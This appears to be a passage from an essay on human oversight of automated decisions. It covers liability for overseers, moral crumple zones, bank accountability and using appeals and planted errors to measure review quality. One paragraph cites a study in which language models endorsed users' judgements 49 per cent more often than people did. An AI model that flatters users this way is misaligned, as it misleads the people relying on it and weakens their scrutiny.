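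The In-Mind article accepts much of Green's evidence but would keep human oversight and define it better. It says an organisation should first decide whether the person is there to catch errors, explain decisions or make them contestable, and then give that person suitable training and working conditions. It also recommends making oversight one layer of protection among several. The two positions overlap, since Green would allow any form of oversight that an agency had shown to work. Green is stricter, however, in that an agency without such evidence couldn't go ahead.

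Public approval also has weaknesses. A council might approve a fraud tool that mainly burdens people who rarely vote, or software that the supplier changes substantially a month later. Voters can force officials to drop a tool that works, as happened with the tool for Flint's water pipes. Like human review, a vote can give people false reassurance. Green's requirement for evidence is the more valuable half of the proposal, and it could apply to a private insurer too, with a regulator taking the council's place.

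### Blame without control

Detroit police arrested a Black man because facial recognition software had wrongly matched him to a suspect. All three companies behind the system blamed the officers. The police chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96 per cent of the time, but also blamed the officers and said on television that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

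The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". The person nearest the machine absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Green puts most of the responsibility for the arrest on the chief and the vendors, who introduced the software despite local opposition and its known low accuracy on Black faces. The detective only partly fits Elish's term, because officers could have investigated further before the arrest. Green accepts that operators should bear some responsibility when it was reasonable to expect them to do better.

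Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta considers when a human overseer, such as a caseworker with a target of 200 files a day, should be liable for damages. Her paper covers Spanish and French law, and its abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026). She argues that liability depends on whether the person could control the process and actually did, and that a signature doesn't settle the question. Control requires access to the relevant information, a working understanding of the system, a real chance to contradict it and effective power to intervene.

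Melanie Fink's analysis of Article 14 of the EU's AI Act uses similar markers, which Leiden University (2026) lists as the overseer's authority, their understanding of the system and their working environment. The last more obviously covers the 200-file target, which could prevent effective oversight even by a caseworker who has all the formal powers.

According to Silva Urdaneta, poor oversight alone doesn't make anyone liable. The claimant must show that it caused the harm, which is difficult if a careful reviewer might also have missed the error. Courts can sometimes compensate the claimant for the lost chance of avoiding the harm. Suppose a reviewer signs a wrong refusal without opening the file, and the claimant loses €10,000. If tests with planted errors show that reviewers who open the file catch 60 per cent of such mistakes, a court might award €6,000.

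Liability also does not pass automatically to the employer or the software company when the reviewer lacked control. A court has to ask who controlled the relevant conditions. If the agency set the 200-file target, that is a reason to hold the agency liable, but the software company would be a better candidate if it hid a known fault that caused the refusal.

This approach would make test results important evidence, which might discourage organisations from testing. An agency that plants errors to test its reviewers could end up with a record that they missed 70 per cent of them, and it can avoid creating that record by not testing. Rules that make the organisation prove its review was real, as Colorado's do for employers, reduce the temptation to skip testing.

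### Answering for the whole process

Executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, have suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more than having a human in each loop (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). Financial industry participants had told the Bank that established controls were under strain as newer AI systems moved into core processes (Jakubowski, 2026, *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales*).

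This makes sense for a bank whose software makes a million small decisions a day, because no workforce could check them all and a senior manager can change or stop the system. It is less satisfactory for decisions about someone's liberty, where the argument for having a human decide applies to each individual case. A senior manager can also be accountable in name only. One who receives a monthly report showing a 1 per cent override rate knows little more about the errors than a caseworker who signs files without reading them. The manager should get the catch rate, the accuracy of overrides and the results of re-decided claims, and should have to explain what changed in response to bad results.

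Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that oversight depends less on one person's relationship with a machine than on how professionals work with one another, with the system's developers and with the people their decisions affect. A confident score or a well-written answer may discourage a professional from asking a colleague. Chatbots may also make people less tolerant of criticism. Banks cites a study in which leading language models endorsed users' judgements 49 per cent more often than people did, and users preferred the models that agreed with them.

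The piece is a short opinion article, and a study of agreeable chatbots doesn't show that caseworkers stop consulting each other. But an office could test the idea by giving half its teams a weekly discussion of difficult files and comparing how many planted errors each half catches. Banks's argument also implies that if five of six reviewers miss the same planted error, the fault probably lies in their training, their instructions or what the developers told them, so retraining the reviewer with the worst score won't fix it.

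### Appeals, and the people who never make one

The last way to test oversight is to look at what happens when people challenge decisions. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, received a $350 bill after Cigna refused to pay for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. On his first appeal, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no previous deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. He then went to an independent reviewer, who decided, seven months after the blood test, that it had been medically necessary. ProPublica reports that Cigna eventually paid.

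Few patients appeal. Cigna estimated that 5 per cent of patients would appeal against a PXDX denial. Insurers overall issued more than 49 million denials in 2021, and customers appealed against about 0.2 per cent of them, according to federal data cited by PBS News Hour. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, said insurers know when patients "will grumble but still write a check". Van Terheyden had medical training and was unusually persistent, which fits Huq's worry about who appeals.

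Patients appeal more often in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which cover mainly older Americans. They challenged about one in five refusals to authorise treatment in advance, and about 80 per cent of those challenges succeeded. The chair of a congressional committee gave these figures in a letter that ProPublica covered in May 2023. Patients may challenge these refusals more often because an advance refusal can stop treatment, whereas a PXDX denial leaves them with a bill for treatment they have already had.

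The 80 per cent success rate covers only the refusals that were appealed. Of every 100 refusals, about 20 led to an appeal and 16 to a reversal. Nobody reviewed the other 80, so even if every appeal ruling was right, the number of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 16 to 96.

A careful reviewer's decision can also be reversed on appeal. Cigna says its doctors will overturn a denial when a patient supplies information that establishes medical necessity. An agency should therefore separate appeals that succeed on new evidence from those that succeed on the original file. Reversals on the original file are evidence about the agency's reviewers, while reversals on new evidence may show that it asked claimants for too little information.

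Complaints are particularly bad at revealing systematic errors. If a hiring tool takes three points off every applicant who attended a women's college, each rejected applicant sees only their own rejection, not the pattern. An appeals officer who applies the same mistaken rule as the first reviewer will uphold the error, and one who corrects it may fix only that case and leave the software unchanged. Even a large number of complaints may not be enough if nobody with power over the system acts on them, as happened with Robodebt.

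An agency can make up for some of this by sending its appeals officers claims that nobody appealed. Suppose it refuses 1,000 claims. Fifty people appeal and 40 win. The officers then re-decide 100 of the other 950 refusals, chosen at random, and find 12 that were wrong. That suggests about 114 wrong refusals among the people who didn't appeal, though the true number could be from about 67 to 188. Appeals would have corrected roughly a quarter of all the wrong refusals. If several of the 12 have the same cause, such as a date format that the software misreads, the agency should search for every refusal with that cause and reopen those claims without waiting for complaints.
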